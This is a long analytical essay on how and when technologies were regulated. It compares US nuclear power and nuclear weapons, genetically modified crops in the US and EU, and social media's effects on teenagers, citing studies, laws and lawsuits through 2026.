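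*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the construction costs of American reactors. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that. Some of the extra supervision was probably a response to safety rules, so these categories don't isolate regulation's share of the increase, but they make it unlikely that regulation was the only important cause.

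### Reactors in 2026

According to Gale, the world has more than 400 working reactors and more than 50 under construction. American policy has moved back towards encouraging nuclear power. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* page lists the ADVANCE Act of 2024 as the latest change to the law of 1954. Among other things, the act gave the NRC new ways to strengthen its workforce, which could help with staff shortages like those that slowed licensing in the 1960s. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider the straight-line model of radiation risk. The dispute about the Chernobyl death toll therefore also affects how strict future rules will be.

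Gale thinks military attacks and the use of civilian reactors to make weapons material, rather than accidents, are now the greatest dangers of expanding nuclear power. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, and a Russian drone has damaged the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor. Operator training and emergency cooling rules were not designed to prevent such attacks.

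### Scoring the case

| | Civil nuclear power in the United States |
|---|---|
| First qualified warning | 1956 |
| Sustained public controversy | About 1969 |
| First binding rule | 1954 |
| Wide use | Mid-1970s |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | None at home, 1986 abroad |
| Hazard outcome | No known radiation deaths from accidents at power plants |
| Benefit outcome | Large, but much of the potential lost |
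| Attribution | Rules reduced the harm, and caused part of the lost benefit |

The warning date is the date of the safety panel's report on the Detroit reactor. A General Electric manager had told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible, but did not describe a specific danger. Congress argued about the Detroit reactor in 1956, but the press stayed favourable and the wider public did not join in, so 1969 is a better date for the controversy.

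If wide use of nuclear power began in about 1975, when many of the plants from the buying rush were starting up, the first rule came about twenty years earlier and the controversy about six years earlier. But utilities had committed themselves to large reactors by 1967, two years before the public began to argue about them. The controversy therefore came too late to influence the basic choice of design, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

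American nuclear power is a clear success if judged only by its hazard, but it looks much worse once its benefit is considered. In 1962 the AEC, which promoted nuclear power, predicted that reactors might make up half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. By then they supplied only about a fifth of its electricity, and coal supplied about half. If more reactors had replaced coal plants, fewer people would have died from air pollution.

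The United States did not have to give up so much nuclear electricity to keep its reactors safe. France gets more than 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*, and has had no accident like Chernobyl. The United States is therefore best judged to have controlled the hazard well but protected the benefit poorly. Someone who thinks cost would have stopped most of the cancelled reactors anyway could reasonably judge the loss of benefit less harshly.

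### The bomb

Warnings about nuclear weapons came even earlier than those about power stations. In June 1945, before the United States had tested a bomb, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned the government that using one could start an arms race. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and inspect nuclear plants, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and objected to losing its veto over punishments. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United States had a hydrogen bomb by 1952.

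Everyone involved knew the danger, and the proposal came before a second country had the weapon. But each side would have had to trust its main rival first, and more public attention would not have changed that.

Efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb went better. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up.

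The treaty was only part of the reason that nuclear weapons spread less than Kennedy forecast. His forecast may have been too gloomy, and some countries did not build the bomb because an ally promised to protect them. The treaty had the advantage that inspectors can track uranium and plutonium. Vermeer thinks that the American programme to share civil reactor technology probably helped some countries towards a bomb, but it also produced much of the system that now restrains them. The countries that already had nuclear weapons have kept them and are still modernising their stockpiles.

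## Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops offer something close to a natural experiment, because the United States and the European Union had access to the same seeds and science but regulated the seeds very differently. Most of these crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant (Bt) crops carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and make a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

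### Regulating the product or the method

The American debate about genetically modified crops began with a bacterium. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health approved a plan to spray plants in California with bacteria lacking a gene that helps frost form. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the experiment in 1984. McChesney and Adler (1983), in *Biotechnology Released From the Lab*, had already described serious harm that releasing new organisms might cause, and asked whether existing laws could deal with it or Congress should write a new one.

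A White House working group decided that existing laws were mostly adequate for regulating biotechnology. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) assigned products to agencies according to how the products would be used. The Department of Agriculture would oversee plants, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) microbial pesticides. The group argued that existing laws could protect people sooner than a new one, and wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the policy was based on the assumption that the process of genetic modification posed no special risk.

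In practice, regulation still depended on how a plant was made. The Department of Agriculture required a permit to release an engineered plant that contained DNA from a plant pest, and most early ones did, because scientists often used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert genes. Under the framework, companies were supposed to demonstrate safety before selling a product, but in 1992 the FDA made consultation voluntary for most foods from new plant varieties.

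European governments chose to regulate the method used to modify an organism. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or the reshuffling of DNA. It exempted older techniques with a long safety record, including breeders' decades-old practice of using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The directive therefore did not apply to a herbicide-tolerant sunflower bred this way, but it did apply to one given the same trait by inserting a gene.

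Nobody could release a modified organism without a risk assessment and written consent. Developers had to start in containment, then run small trials and then larger ones, moving on only if the previous step had been safe. To sell a seed, a company applied in one country, which had 90 days to assess the application. The other countries then had 60 days to object. If an objection wasn't resolved, the decision went to the European Commission and a committee of national representatives, so a product that had passed its safety assessment could still be rejected in a political vote.

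### From test plots to the European halt

Scientists planted the first genetically modified tobacco in open fields in the United States and France in 1986. A field test of the frost bacteria followed in California in April 1987, after activists had broken into the site and pulled up many of the strawberry plants. Nothing alarming happened in these trials, and public interest in the United States faded. An American company began selling a slow-softening tomato in 1994, and in 1996 farmers started planting herbicide-tolerant soybeans and Bt maize on a large scale. By 2000 more than half of American soybeans were genetically modified.

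Europeans accepted some modified food. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and at a lower price, and it sold well. But that March, British ministers who had spent years calling beef safe admitted that people had probably died from eating cattle with "mad cow" disease. In the autumn, American soybeans arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so manufacturers could not easily tell shoppers what was in their food. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the experiments badly flawed, but by then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing modified ingredients.

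The European Union had authorised 18 genetically modified organisms when approvals stopped. The last, in October 1998, were two carnations with longer-lasting or differently coloured flowers (GMWatch, *Commission approves Syngenta's maize*, 2004). In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had adopted rules on labelling and tracing. One reason they gave was "the need to restore public and market confidence" (eu.dk, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, 1999). Seven more countries promised not to authorise any modified organism until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. No experiment can show a complete absence of harm, so applying that promise literally would have prevented them from ever approving anything.

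The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that this would be a "de facto moratorium", though the ministers could not legally call it one (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOs*, 1999). In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where the European side denied there was any moratorium. The WTO panel found that there had been a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003, a slightly shorter period than the complainants had alleged (WTO, 2006).

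The panel found undue delay in 24 of 27 product applications, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. It also ruled against nine bans by individual countries because none was based on a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had reviewed the countries' evidence and stood by their earlier approvals. But Europe lost mainly on procedure. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not decide whether modified organisms were safe or whether Europe's approval law was legal in general.

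The ruling changed little on European farms. Approvals had resumed in 2004, mostly for imports, and in June 2005 national ministers voted down all eight Commission proposals to lift national bans, as Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) reports. Since 2015 countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming a new safety risk, and more than half have done so. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. European livestock, however, eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year.

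### Is the food safe?

The standard review, the US National Academies of Sciences' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), drew on more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than foods from conventionally bred ones. As one check, it compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism and food allergies in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with trends in Western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them. It found no difference that the crops could explain. The comparison would miss a small effect, because diets and diagnoses differ in many other ways, but it makes a large one unlikely.

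Later feeding experiments support the same conclusion. In an EU-funded study, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) fed rats a herbicide-tolerant maize called NK603 for up to two years and found no adverse effects. The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini had linked the same maize to tumours in rats in 2012, but the journal later retracted his paper.

American regulation did fail at least once. The EPA had approved StarLink, a Bt maize, only as animal feed because people might be allergic to its insecticidal protein, but in 2000 the maize turned up in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested blood from people who thought StarLink had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. The episode seems to have hurt nobody, but it showed that the United States could not reliably keep a modified crop out of the food supply, which would have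 mattered a great deal if the protein had been dangerous.

### Yields, pesticides and weeds

Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined 147 studies and found that genetically modified crops raised yields by 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent on average. The National Academies found that American yields of maize, soybeans and cotton rose no faster after the crops were introduced than before. Both findings can be right because the benefits vary by trait and place. Bt crops help most where insects do heavy damage and farmers lack good insecticides, as in parts of India, whereas herbicide tolerance mainly saves American farmers time and effort. The national trends could also hide a benefit, since yield growth might have slowed without the new seeds.

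The average for pesticides combines opposite results for insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops. *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans* (Perry et al., 2016) used records from thousands of farms between 1998 and 2011. Growers of insect-resistant maize used about 11 per cent less insecticide than other maize growers, but growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used about 28 per cent more herbicide than other soybean growers. These figures measure weight rather than toxicity, and glyphosate is less toxic than some of the chemicals it replaced.

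Many farmers liked glyphosate so much that they used almost no other herbicide. A few weeds happened to survive it, and spraying the same fields every year killed their competitors, so the survivors could reproduce and spread. Glyphosate-resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware soybean fields in 2000. Resistant Palmer amaranth, a weed that can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds per plant, then spread through the American South. Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerated older herbicides, including dicamba, which can evaporate and drift. In 2017, dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans that hadn't been engineered to tolerate it.

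Regulators had planned much better for resistant insects. The EPA treated the Bt protein as a pesticide and required farmers to plant "refuges" of ordinary crops nearby. The idea comes from simple genetics. Suppose that one copy in a thousand of an insect gene gives resistance, and that an insect needs two copies to survive on the crop. Then:

share of insects that survive = 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

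The rare survivors will probably mate with the many ordinary insects from the refuge, so most of their young will carry only one copy of the resistance gene and die on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, the survivors would mostly mate with each other. The method is imperfect because some resistance needs only one copy and some farmers ignored the rule. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik et al., 2023) reports 26 cases of resistance making a Bt crop less effective in the field, but many other pest populations remained susceptible after years of exposure.

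No comparable rule protected glyphosate's effectiveness. A herbicide-tolerant plant is not itself a pesticide, so it fell outside the law that allowed the EPA to require refuges, and the Department of Agriculture mainly asked whether a new crop was a plant pest. The 1986 decision to rely on existing laws therefore left no rule requiring farmers to slow the spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds, which became the worst farming problem. The problem was partly foreseen. In 1990 a group of environmentalists warned in *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest* that such crops would keep farmers dependent on herbicides. But scientists at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the seeds, argued in 1997 that widespread resistance was unlikely because little had appeared in two decades of use.

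In 1999 a laboratory study found that Bt maize pollen could kill monarch caterpillars, and the butterfly became a symbol of the campaign against genetically modified crops. Field studies two years later found that caterpillars rarely met enough pollen to be at risk. But the herbicide glyphosate was removing milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat, from Midwestern fields. Scientists still disagree about how much this contributed to the monarch's decline. British researchers tested the effects on wildlife more directly by splitting about 200 fields between modified and ordinary crops. In 2003 they reported that herbicide-tolerant beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds, whereas tolerant maize left more. These differences depended more on the herbicide regime than on the inserted gene.

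The most worrying newer evidence also concerns spraying. *Down the River* (Dias, Rocha and Soares, 2023) compared Brazilian towns downstream of areas where modified soya expanded with other towns, and estimated that glyphosate in the water caused about 500 extra infant deaths a year. *Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (Reynier and Rubin, 2025) found lower birth weights in American counties suited to the modified crops. Neither study was an experiment, so other changes in farming could explain part of the pattern, and regulators in the United States and Europe still judge glyphosate safe when used as directed. But both studies used large differences between places and times, and suggest that people near the fields may bear a risk that a study of consumers would not detect.

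The feared poisoning of consumers did not occur, and no wild plant took over the countryside after crossing with a modified crop. The actual harms came mostly from how farmers used a chemical alongside the seed.

### The cost of saying no

Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, compared yields across countries and crops as modified seeds became available. They estimated that bans on growing the crops had limited the worldwide gain to about a third of what it could have been, and that poor countries would gain most if the bans were lifted. The estimate depends on the assumption that countries with bans would benefit as much as similar countries without them. European caution influenced other governments. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid, partly because of health fears and partly to protect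 future exports to Europe.

Golden rice is the most famous example of a lost benefit. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the crop in 2000, and it makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade because the crop was delayed. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after a petition by farmers and campaigners including Greenpeace.

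Critics of this calculation doubt that the rice was ready. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that scientists had to redesign it, and they did not produce a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Stone and Glover (2016) argue in *Disembedding grain* that breeders then struggled to make it yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew. Opposition clearly caused some of the delay, since activists destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013 and safety tests took years and cost a lot, but it is unreasonable to blame opposition for all of it. Vitamin capsules and better diets would also have prevented some of the blindness without the rice.

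Many opponents would say that counts of illnesses and harvests don't measure their main concerns. People may want to choose whether to eat modified food even if it is harmless, and farmers who buy patented seed usually have to promise not to save and replant it. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that most experts thought modified foods manageable, but say that opponents had "political legitimacy and some of the evidence on their side". The ministers who halted approvals in 1999 asked for labelling and tracing, which give shoppers a choice. The United States did not have mandatory national labelling until 2022, a quarter of a century after the crops arrived.

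This is a good argument for labels, and probably for stronger rules on seed patents, but a weaker one for bans, which take the choice away from farmers who want the seed and shoppers who don't mind the food. It also does little to justify the Philippine case, since golden rice is visibly yellow and its developers let poor farmers save the seed for free.

### The new European law

Europe's method-based definition became harder to defend once scientists could make small, precise changes with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool first described in 2012. An edited plant may contain no foreign DNA and be indistinguishable from one with a natural mutation. In July 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that the existing law on modified organisms covered such plants.

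On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, though the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* describes some looser requirements, such as authorisations that last indefinitely after their first renewal.

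The law gives more weight to what a plant is and less to how it was made. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides cannot enter the more lightly regulated category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants fits the evidence on weeds better than the old definition did. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti) lists other limits, including restrictions for organic farming, unresolved concerns about patents, and the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microorganisms.

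No edited plant has yet benefited from the regulation, which entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission treats these plants under the old rules. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedure for checking category 1 plants and plans to adopt it in early 2028.

Slovakia is also challenging the law in court, and so is a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited fears about health and called the law just business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). Filing a case does not by itself suspend an EU law, so the 2028 date stands unless a court decides otherwise.

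### Scoring the case

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First qualified warning | 1983 | 1983, from the United States |
| Sustained public controversy | 1984, over bacteria; weak when crops arrived | Late 1996 |
| First binding rule | 1986 | 1990 |
| Wide use | About 2000 | Never as a crop; common as imported feed |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | None from food; resistant weeds by about 2010 | None from food |
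| Hazard outcome | No known harm from eating; serious weed problem; possible harm from spraying | No known harm from eating; little weed problem from these crops |
| Benefit outcome | Mostly kept | Mostly lost on farms, partly kept through imports |
| Attribution | Food hazard probably small anyway | Same for food; restriction avoided some herbicide problems |

The 1983 warning came about seventeen years before genetically modified crops were widely used in the United States, and the first rule came about fourteen years before, so American attention was also early. Europe differed because public controversy there peaked just as the crops reached the market, and because its approval procedure allowed that controversy to stop them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of more attention than about the effect of earlier attention.

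The extra attention does not seem to have made the crops measurably safer to eat. But in the United States, companies still tested their crops and agencies examined them before sale, and both regions used food and feed from many of the same approved varieties. Neither region's experience therefore shows whether unexamined crops would have been as safe.

The European restrictions look more useful if the studies of infants near sprayed fields are right, though governments could have limited spraying without banning seeds. The law was also not responsible for all the lost harvests. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near absence of modified crops in Europe to consumers and the market, and supermarkets did abandon modified ingredients before ministers formally announced the halt. The American contrast between insects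 and weeds is better evidence about the effect of rules, because the same farmers faced both problems in the same years. Regulators required refuges for insects before resistance had spread, but left the use of glyphosate on tolerant crops largely to farmers and the companies that sold it.

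## Social media

Social media are the stock example of a technology that governments regulated too late, but the US Congress passed at least four laws to protect children online before Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook in February 2004. Those laws dealt with pornography and the collection of children's data, and a loud debate about sexual predators soon followed. Officials paid little attention to teenagers' mental health, the hazard people now argue about most, until most teenagers were already using social media.

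### Section 230

In the summer of 1995, *Time* magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover while Congress was debating how to keep such material from children. The resulting law, the Communications Decency Act of February 1996, made it a crime to show minors indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency rules in 1997 because they also restricted lawful speech between adults, but Section 230 of the act remained in force.

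Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two court rulings. In 1991 a judge decided that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, was no more responsible for a defamatory post than a bookshop is for a book. In 1995 another judge decided that Prodigy, which deleted offensive posts, was responsible for the posts it left up, as a newspaper would be. A company therefore took a bigger legal risk by removing offensive posts than by not reviewing posts at all.

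Section 230 removed that risk. Courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and a service can delete offensive material in good faith without becoming liable. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright. In 1997 an appeals court interpreted the protection broadly, ruling that a man could not sue America Online over malicious posts that gave out his phone number, even though he had told the company about them.

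Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all started between 2004 and 2006, so they had this protection from the start. Nobody in Congress in 1996 had seen a feed that an algorithm assembles for each user. By the time such feeds were common, a large industry depended on the rule, and Congress has narrowed it only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. Here legislators made later control harder by acting early, whereas Collingridge worried that people would act too late to change a technology.

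Section 230 also has a good defence, because without it small services might have had to delete anything that could lead to a lawsuit, or stop moderating altogether. The law explains only part of the delay, since it limits lawsuits over users' posts and never prevented Congress from passing rules on data or design.

### Strangers and false birthdays

In 1998, after campaigners showed that websites were using games and prizes to get personal details from children, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Since April 2000, the law has required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Most social networks found it easier to ban children under 13, but a child could get in by typing a false birthday. *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of about 1,000 American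 parents. More than half of those with a twelve-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and most of these parents had helped to create it.

Public fear then shifted to strangers online. From 2004 the NBC series *To Catch a Predator* filmed men arriving to meet people they thought were children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make federally funded schools and libraries block social networks for minors, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In January 2008 MySpace, then the largest network, agreed with 49 state attorneys general to create a task force on the danger. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force concluded in *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008) that the most common threat to minors online was bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people.

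Predators did use these sites, but the danger did not increase as teenagers joined them in large numbers. *Trends in Youth Internet Victimization* (Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2012) compared three national surveys of young internet users. The share who reported an unwanted sexual approach online fell from 19 per cent in 2000 to 13 in 2005 and 9 in 2010.

A few researchers did study mental health early. Kraut and colleagues (1998) gave 73 Pittsburgh households computers and internet access, and reported in *Internet Paradox* that people who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed over the next one to two years. When the team followed up with the same people, most of these effects had disappeared. A regulator acting on the first result would have restricted email and chat rooms because of effects that mostly did not last.

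### Privacy, elections and design

Adults' privacy was the next large controversy. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million users were affected, most of whom had never agreed to share their data with the firm. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect two months after the reports, but legislators had adopted it in 2016, so the scandal did not cause it.

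Russian interference in the 2016 American election caused similar alarm. Facebook estimated that posts by a Russian propaganda group could have reached 126 million people. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers to what respondents had seen on Twitter. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This suggests that counting how many people could have seen propaganda greatly exaggerates its effect, although it does not show that the Facebook posts had no influence.

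The American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in 2011, but sustained public argument about social media and mental health began around 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research in which about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Critics now focused on design features such as endless feeds that have no natural stopping point, autoplay that starts the next video unless the user stops it, and notifications that bring people back after they leave.

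### How large is the harm?

In 2011, 36 per cent of American high-school girls reported in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year. The figure was 57 per cent in 2021 and 53 per cent in 2023. Social media spread over the same period, but so did other possible causes, and the pandemic raised the 2021 figure. Researchers have tried three ways of separating the effect of social media from the effects of other causes.

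The simplest is to compare heavy and light users. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways and may report the most striking result, so the pair ran a very large number of these analyses and looked at the whole range. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. That implies a correlation of about:

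√0.004 ≈ 0.06

where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In one of the datasets, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as using technology did.

Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2020) objected in *Underestimating digital media harm* that this average combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Kelly and colleagues, 2018) examined social media alone among about 11,000 British fourteen-year-olds. Girls who used it for five hours or more a day had depression scores 50 per cent higher than girls who used it for one to three hours. For boys the difference was 35 per cent. But neither study can rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online.

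*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,743 American Facebook users. Of those willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for about $100, a randomly chosen group was paid to do so. They gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and held less polarised political views. Their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, which found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both experiments studied adults just before an election, when feeds may be unusually unpleasant.

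A person who leaves Facebook alone still lives among people who use it. If the damage comes from changes in how a whole school or campus socialises, such experiments will miss it. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, got round this by using Facebook's early history. The site opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers could compare changes in students' mental health:

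effect = change at colleges that had just got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The harm seemed greatest among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus. The method assumes that mental health at colleges with and without Facebook would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the results for earlier years support this. The study also concerns a simple website that students used on desktop computers, before phones and algorithmic feeds made Facebook much harder to stop using.

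The two sides now disagree less about these numbers than about what they imply. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that phones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. In a review of the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) answered that most studies find little or no effect, and that troubled teenagers seek out social media. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) also found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread through 72 countries. But national averages could easily hide harm to teenage girls, who are a small part of each country's population.

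Even a small average effect can matter when nearly everyone is exposed. If depression scores follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of teenagers score above a clinical threshold, worsening everyone's score by 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to about 11.6 per cent. Among the roughly 25 million people aged 12 to 17 in the United States, that is about 400,000 more teenagers above the threshold. This would be serious harm, but it would explain only a small part of the rise in sadness among girls. The best evidence supports a small harmful effect, with a much larger one possible for some teenagers, but nobody has directly measured the effect of using Instagram for ten years from the age of eleven.

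### The new laws

| Law | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | May 2018 | A legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks, including to minors and mental well-being |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for child safety | Remove illegal content and protect children from harmful content |
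| Social Media Minimum Age Act (Australia) | December 2025 | Reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts |

The best-measured effect of the GDPR is a negative one, a fall in the number of apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of the new apps that were never released would probably have been popular.

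The Digital Services Act has had at least one clear effect on addictive design. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened an investigation, and within four months TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. Regulators stopped this feature before it became widespread, which they had not done with the endless feed.

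British regulators began enforcing the child-safety duties on 25 July 2025. Within about two weeks, visits to Pornhub from Britain had fallen by nearly half, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Downloads of VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply at the same time, so some of those visitors were still using the site but were no longer counted as British. The drop is also little evidence about depression, because it concerns pornography, the hazard Congress was worried about in 1995.

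### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further by banning accounts for under-16s on the major platforms. The penalties apply to companies rather than to children or parents. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

Surveys of the children suggest a smaller effect. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first results from a two-year study by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or made new ones. They do not seem to have switched to AI chatbots, since Holt's *Australia's social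 media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no significant change in their use.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent of the adolescents said they had used a fake account, and others used a friend's or relative's. Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban did not cover. If the younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the ban had a slightly larger effect than the change in their use indicates, but the sample is too small to be confident of this.

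The Australian government defended its social media ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable, since a law that many teenagers break can still delay when they start or help parents say no. The regulator was still investigating five platforms for failing to comply, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Three months of weak enforcement is a poor test of what strict enforcement would do. Neither set of results shows whether children became healthier.

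By June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws without waiting to find out whether such laws work. If the laws all take effect at about the same time, researchers will have fewer useful comparisons between countries for judging them.

### Suing over design

In the United States, most of the pressure on the platforms has come from lawsuits. Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies built their products rather than what users posted. In 2021, a federal appeals court set an important precedent by letting parents sue Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car that had been travelling at over 100 miles an hour.

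In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed. In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

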